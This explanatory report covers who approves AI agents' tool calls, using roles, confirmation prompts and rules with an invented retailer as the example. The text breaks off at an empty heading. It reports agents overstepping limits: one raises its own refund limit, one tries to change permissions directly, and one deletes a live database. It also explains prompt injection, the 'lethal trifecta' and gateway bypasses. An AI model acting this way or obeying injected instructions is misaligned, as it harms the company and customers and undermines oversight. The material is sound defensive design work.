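# Named approvers for AI agent actions: role-based authorisation, in-workflow confirmation and conditional rules

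## What an approval is and who can give one

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acts on other computer systems as well as writing text. Companies use agents to answer customers, resolve IT requests, write code and draft reports. With access to the right systems, an agent can send an email, which can't be taken back, pay out money, delete a customer's record or change a live website. An organisation that deploys an agent must therefore decide which actions it may take without asking, which need a person's consent, and who can give that consent.

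Definitions of an agent vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features instead of giving a definition: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents more narrowly, as systems that combine a language model with ordinary software to run external tools. The narrower definition suits a discussion of approval better because people are nearly always approving or refusing the use of a tool. A tool is a function outside the model, and a tool call is a single request to run it with specific values, such as refund(order, amount).

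### One tool call from proposal to effect

In an invented example, an online retailer has an AI support agent that can look up orders, write to customers and issue refunds. A customer reports that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a $40 refund. The retailer has connected the model to its systems through the Model Context Protocol, a published standard whose *Tools* page (2026) sets out the order of events.

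1. The client, which is the program that runs the conversation with the model, asks a server for its list of tools. The server is the software in front of the retailer's order and payment systems. It returns each tool's name, a description and the arguments the tool expects.
2. The model receives the customer's message together with that list and selects a tool. Its output is a short piece of structured text: the name "refund", an order number and the amount 40.
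3. The client sends the request to the server.
4. The server runs the function, the payment provider credits the customer's card, and a result comes back.
5. The client passes the result to the model, which may then propose a further call, for instance a message telling the customer that her money is on its way.

No money moves before the fourth step. Until then, the refund is a proposal that the client or the server can still discard. An instruction telling the agent never to refund more than $100 influences what the model is likely to propose, but it doesn't guarantee that a larger refund won't reach the payment system. For that reason, IMDA advises organisations to block a tool with access controls where they can, rather than rely on a prompt telling the agent not to use it.

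The standard makes some checks compulsory and others advisory. Servers must validate the inputs of each call and implement proper access controls. Clients should show the inputs to the user and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and a human should always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. A retailer could therefore follow the standard without having anyone approve anything. The standard also recommends asking "the user" for confirmation, and in a support chat the user is the customer asking for the money.

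### Availability, permission, approval and accountability

"Letting the agent do refunds" can mean that the refund tool is connected, that the agent has a standing right to use it, that somebody agreed to a particular refund, or that somebody is accountable for the money. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys recent research on keeping agents within their authorised bounds and uses terms that distinguish most of these meanings.

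A tool is available when the agent is able to call it, whether or not the agent is authorised to. In a well-organised system, the available tools are nearly the same as the authorised ones, since a server that follows the Model Context Protocol can list only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. The two differ widely for agents that work a computer through its screen and browser. Such an agent can do whatever a person could do at the same machine, as IMDA points out, so every button on the retailer's administration site is available to it, including those nobody considered.

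Zhou and Zhang define a permission as a unit of policy that stands for one specific allowed operation, such as issuing refunds. A permission is part of authority, the whole scope of resources that a person, agent or service may reach and of effects it may produce. When the retailer's support manager sets the agent to work, she makes a grant, which means she delegates part of her authority to it under stated conditions and within company policy. Each permission covers only its own operation, so permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to anyone.

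A permission lasts until it expires or somebody withdraws it, whereas an approval is given on a particular occasion. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation, from a user or a designated reviewer, that either permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. The approver should know which of the two is being requested. An approver who agrees to one $900 refund spends the company's money once, but one who agrees that the agent may issue refunds of that size from now on creates a permission and will not see the later refunds.

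Whether a task needs an approval can depend on how the agent does it. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for a plan that achieves the goal well enough and needs only the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none. The retailer's agent could return the $40 to the card that paid for the kettle, or it could collect the customer's bank details and make a transfer. Both plans satisfy the customer, but the transfer requires access that the agent does not yet have. An approver who sees only the transfer will probably assume that the task requires the extra access.

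Accountability, the duty to answer for the result, stays with people however the decision was made. IMDA places it on the organisations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* gives a reason, using the example of rescuing a failed physics simulation campaign (2026). A scientist doing this work knows that her actions may harm her own future, which makes her more careful before anything goes wrong. If an autonomous system makes a mistake, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it, not on the process that chose the action.

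Somebody therefore has to record who those people are. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes separate records of ownership, which binds the agent to a responsible human, and delegation, which gives the agent a right to act for a limited time. Companies often lose the link between agent and human by letting the agent log in with an employee's password. The log then shows the employee issuing the refund, and nobody can tell afterwards whether she did. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that an earlier NIST paper had the same aim, so that an auditor could trace an action to the agent, and from the agent to the human authority that delegated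 the permissions.

### Whose yes counts, and for what

If the customer's message ends with "your manager has already approved this", that sentence becomes part of the text the model works from. It may even be true, but it is only a claim that an approval exists. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that may influence an agent's choices and a source with the authority to change what the agent may do. A staff directory, for example, can supply the manager's name and address but has no authority to approve a refund. Restricting the form of the answer does not help either. A workflow may accept only "yes" or "no" to the question of whether a confidential draft can leave the company, but a "yes" is valid only if its source had the right to give it.

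*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on personal assistants that deal with third parties, separates three questions: whom the assistant represents, whether an instruction or approval is valid for that party, and whether the resulting action stays within scope. The support agent talks with the customer but represents the retailer. The customer is the initiating user, the person whose request set the agent to work. She can confirm her own delivery address but cannot approve a payment on the retailer's behalf. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. By the same logic, a clerk who may refund up to $100 on her own cannot authorise a $900 refund by pressing a button in the agent's window.

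Formal authority alone does not make someone a real approver. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on agents in small and medium-sized companies, assigns each decision to the function that owns it, so an agent may prepare the validation of an invoice, but finance owns the payment. It adds that a reviewer needs time, criteria, access to the evidence, training and the authority to reject, and is otherwise "formally responsible but practically powerless". In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, says they should name a specific person for each such decision, who can object without penalty. Both sources offer advice that does not rest on measurement, but an approval seems to be worth little without these conditions.

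Such a person is called a named approver, an identified individual who has the authority to approve a category of action and who answers for the decision. The approver does not answer for everything that follows from it. In a case that IMDA describes, PwC Singapore has one role answer for whether a report-drafting agent suits its purpose, a separate team answer for its design and monitoring, and the specialists who use the drafts answer for approving them. If the retailer's refund tool credits the wrong card, the manager who approved the right refund is not at fault.

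An approval also has limits, which software can fail to enforce. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, but then issues the agent a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service would accept that credential for a message to Bob as well. The same error at the retailer would turn approval of a $40 refund on one order into permission to issue any refund. Zhou and Zhang require that controls allow only effects that the approved policy permits. Controls may be stricter than the approval, though this prevents some useful work.

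Repetition causes a different problem. If the payment system times out and the agent tries again, the customer can be refunded twice, receiving $80 in total. Ordinary software has long handled this by giving all attempts at the same refund one fixed identifier, so the payment service can recognise a duplicate. This works less well with agents, because they may respond to a timeout by changing the plan, for example by issuing store credit, so that the second attempt no longer looks like the first. Withdrawing the approval blocks further attempts, but someone still has to check with the payment service whether the original payment went through. An approver agrees to an effect on the world, which may take several tool calls to carry out. Zhou and Zhang see no need for a fresh approval while those calls stay within the scope of the approved decision.

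### Three ways to decide

Organisations have three main methods for deciding whether a call goes ahead. Role-based authorisation allows or refuses the call according to the role that a person or agent holds. In-workflow confirmation pauses the agent until a particular person says whether she agrees to the action. A conditional rule checks the facts of the call against a written test and returns allow, deny or escalate. Escalating means sending the decision to a person, or to someone with more authority.

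A person decides in all three methods, but at different times. With roles, a manager decides when assigning the role, perhaps months before the kettle breaks. With confirmation, someone decides when the agent proposes the refund. With a rule, somebody decides when writing the rule, and the software then applies that person's judgement to cases she has never seen. The timing affects what the person can know. A manager assigning a role knows nothing about this customer. Someone confirming the refund can look at the order and the photograph of the crack, but she has to be available at the time. Timing also affects who answers for a bad refund. If a rule let the refund through, nobody clicked "approve", so the organisation needs to ask the person who signed off the rule.

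Researchers and companies have favoured different moments for approval. Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions and found that only three enforce those permissions by asking the user to judge compliance as the work proceeds. Of the five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026, four asked users to do this at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action under a permissions policy, and they found no way to consent in advance. Claude and Codex also appeared to use a second AI model to review actions automatically. This fits none of the three methods neatly, because a person decided to trust the reviewing model but nobody wrote down the test it applies.

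### A day at the retailer

The invented retailer's agent also takes requests from staff, including requests to change the website and open accounts for new colleagues. These daily volumes are illustrative.

| Kind of call | Example | Calls per day |
|---|---|---|
| Record reads | Look up an order | 2,000 |
| External messages | Write to a customer or a courier | 400 |
| Refunds | Return the price of a cracked kettle | 150, of which 5 are large |
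| Record deletions | Erase a closed customer account | 4 |
| Production changes | Alter the returns form on the live site | 3 |
| Grants of access | Let a new colleague open order files | 2 |

Of the 2,559 calls a day, 78 per cent are reads. The large refunds, deletions, production changes and grants of access account for 14, about half of one per cent. A person could review 14 requests carefully but not 2,559, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading.

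The 400 messages are a harder case than either extreme. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classes sending an external email as irreversible, along with deleting a database, but most of the retailer's messages will just say that a parcel is late.

For each row of the table, the retailer has to choose one or more methods and name the person who will decide. It also has to settle in advance what happens to a call when that person is asleep, is on leave or has left the company.

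## Sorting tool calls into categories

A tool category groups an agent's calls by their consequences, so one approval arrangement covers every route to the same result, including tools added later. For example, money leaves the company whether the retailer's agent uses the refund tool or operates the payment provider's website. Choosing an approver for each call would be impractical, and choosing one for each tool is difficult because the set of tools keeps changing. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may add or remove tools and notify the client. Tool names are only meant to be unique within a single server, so an agent may have two tools called "search" that search different things. The consequences that worry the retailer are more stable than the set of tools.

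A category is usable if the same person has the knowledge to judge every call in it and authority over the consequences. A $40 refund and a $900 refund can share a category because judging either means looking at the order, the photograph and the refund policy, and both come out of the same budget. Refunds above the clerk's $100 limit go to somebody with more of the same authority. Deleting a closed customer account and deleting an outdated product page belong in separate categories, because the first requires knowing how long the company must keep its records and the second requires knowing what it still sells.

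### Reading, writing and deleting

GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which documents a beta feature of its platform for storing and releasing code, uses a simple scheme with three categories. Read tools only retrieve or display information, write tools create or modify resources, and delete tools delete or irreversibly remove them. Unless an administrator has set another mode for the user's role, read tools run without prompting the user, while write and delete tools wait for the user's approval.

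This is quick to apply, and at the retailer it would let 2,000 calls a day run immediately. It helps little with the other 559. The "write" category would include a note about a late parcel, a refund, a new returns form and a colleague's access to order files, which take four different kinds of knowledge to judge. The "delete" category leaves out irreversible actions that erase nothing, such as sending an email. Writes and deletes also get the same treatment by default, so the distinction has no effect until an administrator changes one of the modes.

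GitLab's documentation is inconsistent about tools that nobody has configured. One passage applies the default for the tool's class, so a write would need approval, while another says the tool is always allowed. IMDA advises denying by default any action that has no approval policy, which is safer when tools can appear before anyone at the company has looked at them.

### Which errors are worse

In version 1.5 of the IMDA framework, published in May 2026, risk depends on how likely an error is and how much damage it would do. Four of the five factors that affect damage can distinguish a refund from a message when the same agent does both. Most of the factors that affect likelihood can't, because they describe the agent and its job, such as the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task.

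One way to sort tool calls is by reversibility. IMDA contrasts a meeting, which an agent can easily reschedule, with an email to an outside party. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. If the agent puts a wrong price on the retailer's site, restoring the old page takes a minute, but customers may already have bought at the wrong price.

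Access to sensitive data also raises the risk, more so if the agent can store the data between sessions. Exchanging data with outside services or sources increases both the likelihood of harm and the potential damage. An agent that sends data to outside services can leak it, and one that takes in outside content is more exposed to prompt injection, text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The last of the four factors is scope, which covers whether the agent can modify data or only read it, and how many different actions its tools allow.

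From considerations like these, IMDA derives four kinds of checkpoint at which a person should approve:

- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- outlier or atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
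- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

Taken literally, the second kind alone would send every message, refund and deletion to a person, a total of 554 of the retailer's calls a day. Most of these are routine, so the retailer has to make finer distinctions within messages and payments. The third kind can't be a category, because any type of call can be atypical. Looking up an order is routine, but something is wrong if the agent opens 300 orders during a single customer's chat.

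Ranking calls by risk also doesn't settle who should judge them. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request on the severity of an error, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent of requests, including password resets, went into a fully automated tier. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval before the agent acts, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include production deployments and permission changes. The middle tier includes both failed connections between systems and updates to the chart of accounts, the list of headings under which a company records its transactions. The risk may be similar, but an engineer who can judge the first could easily miss a mistake in the second. A company therefore has to sort calls by subject as well as risk to choose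 the right person to approve them.

### Why a tool's name is not enough

Some tools do one thing, while others run whatever text they receive. The Model Context Protocol's documentation gives an example of the second kind, execute_sql, which takes a region and a database query. The query might look up the kettle order, change its price or delete every customer. If the retailer classes the tool as a read, nobody has to approve deletions, but if it classes the tool as a deletion, someone has to approve every lookup. The same problem arises with a browser or a shell (a program for operating a computer by typing commands). For such tools, the category must depend on the call's arguments and its target, the record, file, address or system it acts on.

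Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) software for testing AI models, can do some of this sorting. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, an Inspect policy is a list of approvers, each paired with a pattern for the tools it handles. An approver can be a person or a program that approves, rejects or escalates calls, and Inspect rejects any call that no pattern matches. The simplest patterns match tools by name. For example, a policy can require a person to approve shell and Python calls and let all other calls run automatically.

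For a tool that performs many kinds of action, a pattern can also test the arguments. The documentation's example is a tool that operates a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. A person must approve the call if its "action" argument is "key" or ends in "_click". Other actions, such as looking at the screen, run without approval. Submitting a form needs approval because it takes a click or a key press.

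These patterns can identify a click but not the button under the pointer. "Next page" and "Issue refund" both take a left click, so a person has to approve both. A dedicated refund tool is easier to govern because its arguments are an order and an amount, which software can check. The retailer can avoid many needless approval requests by giving its agent narrow tools like this and withholding the general ones. A read-only database login is a similar restriction, since no query made with it can delete anything. IMDA advises against giving an agent write access to tables in sensitive databases unless the agent strictly needs it.

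Checks on the text of a command are less dependable. UK AISI sketches an approver that allows the shell commands ls, echo and cat, which respectively list files, print text and display a file. But echo can also overwrite a file if the rest of the command sends its output there, and cat can display a file of passwords. IMDA describes a similar case with CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. After a developer approves a command that fetches a page of documentation, a later command may fetch the same page and then write to an unexpected file. CodeBuddy monitors for such additions and can require fresh approval.

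In one mode of the coding agent Codex, the model proposes a single call that runs a script. Inspect's policies review that call but not the calls the script makes to tools outside its isolated environment. UK AISI notes that those inner calls fail unless a developer has switched off the requirement that the model propose each call.

### What a tool's own labels guarantee

Servers can attach labels, called annotations, to the tools they offer. A blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four that bear on risk: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes destroy data or only add to it, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool makes changes, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. Many servers provide no labels, and clients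 differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The protocol calls these labels hints because it doesn't guarantee that they are true. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so clients must treat labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. The retailer can reasonably trust the labels on servers it runs itself, but even an accurate label describes the tool rather than a particular call, so execute_sql carries the same label for every query. A group of companies that build these systems is still discussing whether some labels should depend on the circumstances of the call.

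The labels also don't cover money or authority. A refund adds a payment and erases nothing, so an honest programmer could mark the refund tool as non-destructive. The Model Context Protocol post recommends using the labels to decide when to show a confirmation prompt, or as one of several inputs to a company's rules, and relying on firmer controls, such as network restrictions, for guarantees. The labels are good enough for the retailer's first sort, which somebody then corrects by hand.

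### Changes to the agent itself

When an agent changes its own permissions or configuration, it can affect tool calls in every other category. Suppose the retailer keeps the $100 refund limit in a settings file, and a member of staff asks the agent to find out why a $300 refund keeps failing. The agent raises the limit to $1,000, and the refund goes through. The change is easy to reverse, but until someone reverses it, the agent can issue $900 refunds that no person sees.

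*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web service that treats such changes separately. Its AI agents write and run scientific computations on shared machines. An agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking for approval. A write anywhere else in the user's home directory always needs approval, because it could change what the agent is permitted to do by altering the agent's own configuration or the commands that the shell runs at startup. The agent may use the same tool in both cases, and only the target differs. The developers chose this boundary after trying out the deployed system.

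The rule works because Studio keeps its agents' configuration outside the project. If an agent read its permissions from a file in the project folder, the same rule would let it change them without a confirmation prompt. The evidence is also limited, because the system's users have mainly been its developers and their collaborators, and the case studies show the controls operating as designed without measuring how many harmful writes they stopped. Thareja and colleagues would let another class of action run unattended only if there were evidence that agents do it reliably without correction. They had built a way to record this but had not yet collected any users' answers.

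At the retailer, the category should cover the agent's instructions, its tools, its limits, the rules that sort its calls, and connections to new servers, which bring new tools. According to IMDA, Tencent requires a check of whether a newly connected server can be trusted before its first use.

### Reads that add up to a disclosure

By default, GitLab, Tencent and PegasusAI Studio let an agent read data without asking for approval. Each read may be harmless by itself, but the retailer's agent also talks to strangers. Suppose a customer gives her neighbour's name and asks what happened to "my other order". The agent looks up the neighbour, opens the order and replies with the delivery address. It has disclosed where somebody lives to a stranger through two ordinary reads and one ordinary message.

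The Model Context Protocol post discusses how attackers can exploit a combination of capabilities that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside. Models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions an attacker has hidden in an email or a web page, so a single email or page can make the agent collect private data and send it out. Researchers have demonstrated the attack with a calendar entry, a server that gave the agent access to the calendar and a tool that runs code. Users often combine tools from several servers, and a label on a single tool can't show what the combination makes possible.

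Some reads can themselves disclose data. When an agent fetches a web page, it sends the page's address to the site that hosts it, and that address can include a customer's details. By default, Tencent's CodeBuddy can read local files freely but needs approval for network requests.

The right category for a call can therefore depend on what the agent has already read. The Model Context Protocol post gives an example rule that blocks tools that can reach outside systems once a session has accessed private data. The retailer couldn't use this rule, because nearly every support chat requires the agent to read a customer's order and then write to that customer. A narrower check would compare a message's recipient with the person whose records the agent has opened, and block the message if they don't match.

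### The retailer's categories

The invented retailer's calls fall into seven categories. Six are the kinds of call in its daily figures, and the seventh is for changes to the agent. A web request that contains customer data counts as an external message. A call that doesn't fit any category doesn't run until somebody has assigned it to one.

| Category | Example | Effect | Reversibility | Who an error harms |
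|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record reads | Look up the kettle order | The agent obtains personal data | Nothing to restore, but nobody can recall data that has reached an outsider | The customer whose data it is |
| External messages | Tell a customer that a parcel is late | Someone outside receives information or a promise | None; the retailer can only send a correction | The recipient, anyone the message describes, and the retailer if it has to keep a promise |
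| Refunds | Return $40 to a customer's card | Money leaves the company | Partial; recovery depends on the recipient or the payment provider | The retailer, and the customer if the money goes to the wrong card |
| Record deletions | Erase a closed customer account | The company loses the record | Only from a backup, if one exists | The customer, and any department that needed the record |
| Production changes | Alter the returns form on the live site | Every visitor gets the new version | Full for the page, but not for orders and returns made in the meantime | Visitors to the site, and the retailer |
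| Grants of access | Let a new colleague open order files | A person can see or do more | Full for the grant, but not for what the person has already seen or done | Customers whose files are now open |
| Changes to the agent | Raise its refund limit or connect a new server | Later calls run under different controls | Full for the setting, but not for every call made under it | Anyone in the rows above |

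## Role-based authorisation

Under role-based authorisation, a support clerk at the retailer can read orders and issue refunds of up to $100 because she is a support clerk, and a newly hired clerk gets the same permissions on her first day.

### Users, roles and permissions

Researchers call the method role-based access control. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) argued in *Role-Based Access Controls* that it suits civilian organisations better than discretionary access control, in which individual users, usually file owners, decide who may open a file. In its history of the field, NIST credits them with a formal model in which people gain access only through roles.

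Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, set out a fuller framework. Its base model has four sets:

- U, the users
- R, the roles, each a job function with some authority and responsibility attached
- P, the permissions, each a right to perform some operation on one or more objects
- S, the sessions, each a period in which one user works with some of her roles switched on

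Two relations connect these sets. User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, records who holds which role, and permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, records what each role allows. A user can hold several roles and a role can have several holders, and the same is true of roles and permissions. In a session s, the user can switch on only roles that UA gives her, and her permissions are those of all the active roles together:

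permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s) }

A user with a powerful role can keep it inactive until a task needs it. Sandhu and colleagues treat users as human beings for simplicity, but note that the concept of a user extends to "intelligent autonomous agents". An AI agent can therefore be a user with its own role.

Assigning permissions through roles saves a lot of record-keeping. If 12 clerks each need the same eight permissions, assigning them directly takes 96 entries, whereas a role takes 20, one for each clerk and one for each permission. *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference* (1999) argues that roles also improve security, because the more direct links a company has to manage, the more likely people are to keep access they should have lost.

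Sandhu and colleagues put permissions to alter the sets and relations themselves in a separate class, called administrative permissions. Two of the retailer's categories can involve administrative permissions. Letting a new colleague open order files may add a pair to UA, and raising the agent's refund limit changes PA.

### Separation of duties

The framework also allows constraints that rule out some combinations of users, roles and permissions. The best known is separation of duties, which prevents one person from both requesting and approving the same sensitive action. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of issuing a cheque, which requires both an accounting clerk and an account manager.

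*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines static separation of duty using a set of roles and a number n, where no user may be assigned n or more roles from the set. If the set is {refund requester, refund approver} and n is 2, nobody at the retailer can hold both roles. This rule is easy to check but awkward for a small team, because the support manager, who approves refunds, could not help with customers' requests in a busy week.

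The dynamic form restricts which roles a person can have active at once, so the manager could hold both roles but would have to switch one off before using the other. By itself, this wouldn't stop her from requesting a refund in the morning and approving it in the afternoon. The retailer's software must also compare the requester's name with the approver's on each refund. When an agent files the request, the software must treat the user who initiated it as the requester. If it compares the manager with the agent instead, it will find two different parties and let her approve her own request.

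Many companies arrange roles in a hierarchy, in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones. This can defeat the separation between requesting and approving. For example, a support manager who inherits a clerk's permissions can request the refunds she approves. Ferraiolo and colleagues count inherited roles when they apply the static rule, so nobody could hold that manager's role. Narrow roles for requesting and approving avoid the conflict.

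### Acting alone and approving for others

"The support manager is authorised for large refunds" can mean two things. Her role may let her issue a large refund without asking anyone, or it may let her approve one that somebody else has requested. A company can assign either permission without the other. For example, a finance officer might approve large refunds without having access to the refund tool.

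Agent products often merge permission to act with authority to approve. In GitLab's scheme, a user's role can determine whether a prompt appears, but any prompt goes to that same user. Switching off the prompts for senior staff removes a check on their own agents without making them approvers of what other people's agents do.

The confusion is more serious when a company assigns a role to the agent. Suppose the retailer gives its agent the support manager's role so that it can issue large refunds. If that role includes permission to approve requests, the agent can approve its own. An agent's role should contain only permissions to act or to request approval.

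### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can log in with its user's account, with an account that many users share, or under its own identity. If it uses a clerk's account, it can do everything the clerk can do, including tasks nobody meant to give the agent.

A shared service account usually needs broader permissions than an individual user's account, because it must cover whatever any of its users might need. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, describes giving an agent a shared administrator account as the fast way to get a demonstration working. When someone later asks why a person can see certain data, the log records only the service account, not who wanted the access or who approved it.

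With its own identity, the agent has a role of its own, and other systems can refuse it things they would allow a person. They still need to know for whom it is working. Vuppala recommends a published standard, OAuth Token Exchange, which lets an agent act on a user's behalf while the system records both identities. A system that knows both can apply the intersection rule:

effective permissions = agent's permissions ∩ initiating user's permissions

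The symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both sets". The rule follows from the company's limits on the agent and the principle that users can't delegate more authority than they have. The table applies the rule to the retailer, using illustrative permissions.

| Request | The agent may | The initiating user may | Both may |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk asks for a $40 refund | Issue refunds up to $100 | Issue refunds up to $100 | Issue this refund |
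| The support manager asks for a $900 refund | Issue refunds up to $100 | Issue larger refunds | Issue only the first $100, so not this refund |
| A warehouse worker asks for a colleague to have access to order files | Request access and grant it | Request access | Request access |
| An IT administrator asks for the same access | Request access and grant it | Request access and grant it | Grant access |

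The agent's limit decides the result in the second row, and the user's limit decides it in the third. The rule sets an upper bound on what the agent can do without further authority. A call outside the bound may still be right, but someone with authority over it has to approve it. A call inside the bound may also need approval, for example if the company wants a second person to agree to the administrator's grant.

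Applied literally, the rule would block every refund a customer requests in a support chat, because the customer is the initiating user and has no permission to issue refunds. The retailer could send all these requests to a person, or create a customer role with a narrow permission, such as refunding the customer's own order to the card that paid for it. The same role would also prevent the agent from disclosing the neighbour's address. The agent may read every order but a customer may read only her own, so the intersection of their permissions excludes the neighbour's order.

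### The confused deputy

A program that acts for others may have privileges they lack. It becomes a "confused deputy" when someone gets it to use those privileges for the wrong party. Ordinary software can make this mistake, but an agent is easier to misdirect because it accepts requests in plain language and looks for ways to satisfy them.

Vuppala's team saw an agent overstep in this way while testing its ability to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do so.

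At the retailer, a temporary worker could tell the agent that her manager is away and that she needs access to customers' addresses before the van leaves. If the agent works through an administrator's account, the order system treats the request as the administrator's and allows it. Under the intersection rule, the system refuses because the agent is acting for a temporary worker, who can't grant access to anyone. In Vuppala's design, the agent can't grant access at all. A separate service does that, taking the details from the approved request rather than from the agent and checking that the approver still has authority over the dashboard.

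The intersection rule gives less protection when the initiating user has wide powers. For example, the support manager might ask the agent to summarise a customer's email that contains hidden instructions to issue a refund. The manager and the agent both have permission to issue refunds, so the rule would not stop the agent from following those instructions.

### aiAuthZ: checking the role outside the agent

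*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a working system that ties each tool call to a verified person and their role. The system is a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. A call passes through it as follows.

1. The user sends a message with a signature, a code computed from the message, her identity, the session, the time and a number used only once. Computing it takes a secret key issued to her. The gateway checks the signature and rejects messages that are more than 300 seconds old or that repeat a number.
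2. The gateway ties the session to that user. Every tool call must cite her latest verified message, which expires after a limited time. If the text of a message claims that the owner has approved something, the claim has no effect on whose permissions apply.
3. The gateway looks up the user's role, which is owner, member, guest or system, and checks whether the policy lets that role use the tool. In the supplied configuration, it denies any tool that the policy doesn't mention.
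4. If the role passes, the gateway checks the call's arguments, such as recipients and web addresses, and how often the tool has run.
5. It records the decision in an audit log. Each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so a later edit or deletion breaks the chain.
6. It returns allow or deny before the call has any effect.

The gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for. If a permission system runs inside the agent's own process, anyone who gains control of that process can tamper with it. The separation would also have prevented the earlier accident in which the retailer's agent raised its own refund limit, because the agent couldn't have read or edited the file that holds the limit. It works only if every sensitive call goes through the gateway. When Kodathala left two agent programs' built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools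 and bypassed the gateway. The strongest remedy he offers is to keep the passwords for other systems on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it can't log in to them.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks adapted from a published study in which researchers tried to mislead working agents. He ran each attack five times and counted it as a failure if the model made the dangerous call even once. The fully tested models refused between 38 and 100 per cent of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused half. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool.

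That last result was almost certain from the start, because the test reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and treated the caller as someone else. Kodathala acknowledges that a policy written to deny such requests will naturally deny them. The experiment does establish that the outcome no longer depends on which model the company uses.

Kodathala's comparison on nine case studies is more informative about the value of identity. The full system blocked all nine attacks, while a version that checked arguments but not who was asking blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner legitimately needs, so a policy without identities would have had to allow the tool for everyone or for no one. Kodathala built the weaker version to imitate a rival design rather than running the rival's own code.

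The gateway can also block legitimate actions. In a simulated banking test, it blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but also a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 per cent on both models tested. The attack had not succeeded on either model without the gateway. A check on recipients, not the role check, caused both the blocked calls and the drop in completed tasks.

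The retailer would also need a secret key for each user, which is easier to arrange for staff than for customers. The gateway can compute the same signatures as the user, so its operator could in principle forge one. The log is therefore good evidence for the company but weaker evidence in a dispute with an employee who denies having asked for a refund.

The design uses roles to decide who may act, and it can only allow or deny a request. A clerk's request for a $900 refund would stop at the gateway unless the retailer added a way to send it to an approver.

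### What a role check misses

Role checks are fast and predictable. Kodathala found that each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the model's own work took 1 to 12 seconds. At 0.03 milliseconds each, checking all 2,559 of the retailer's daily calls would take less than a tenth of a second. The same role and tool always produce the same answer, so staff can learn in advance what they may do.

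A role grants the same permission in every case, which is also its main weakness. A clerk who may refund $40 for the cracked kettle may also refund $40 on the wrong order. Nolan (2026) reports what this can lead to in the *Fortune* article *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the live one, including a database with years of course material. He later recovered the data with help from his hosting company. The access he had given the agent covered both the live system and the duplicates, so it didn't stop the agent from deleting the wrong one.

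A role check also does not follow a task from one call to the next, so it can miss a disclosure built up from several permitted calls. Sandhu and colleagues exclude the control of sequences from their model, giving the example of a purchase request that must pass through several steps before it becomes an order.

Companies can make roles more precise by dividing them, but the number of roles grows quickly. If the retailer split its refund role by three bands of value, four product lines and five countries, it would have 60 roles to maintain. A conditional rule can test the same facts without a separate role for each combination. Companies may instead be tempted to keep a few broad roles and add a permission whenever somebody is blocked. It can be hard to notice how much a role's permissions have grown. Ferraiolo and colleagues made it optional for a system to list everything a role permits,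 because many well-accepted products in 2001 couldn't do so.

### The Kiro interruption

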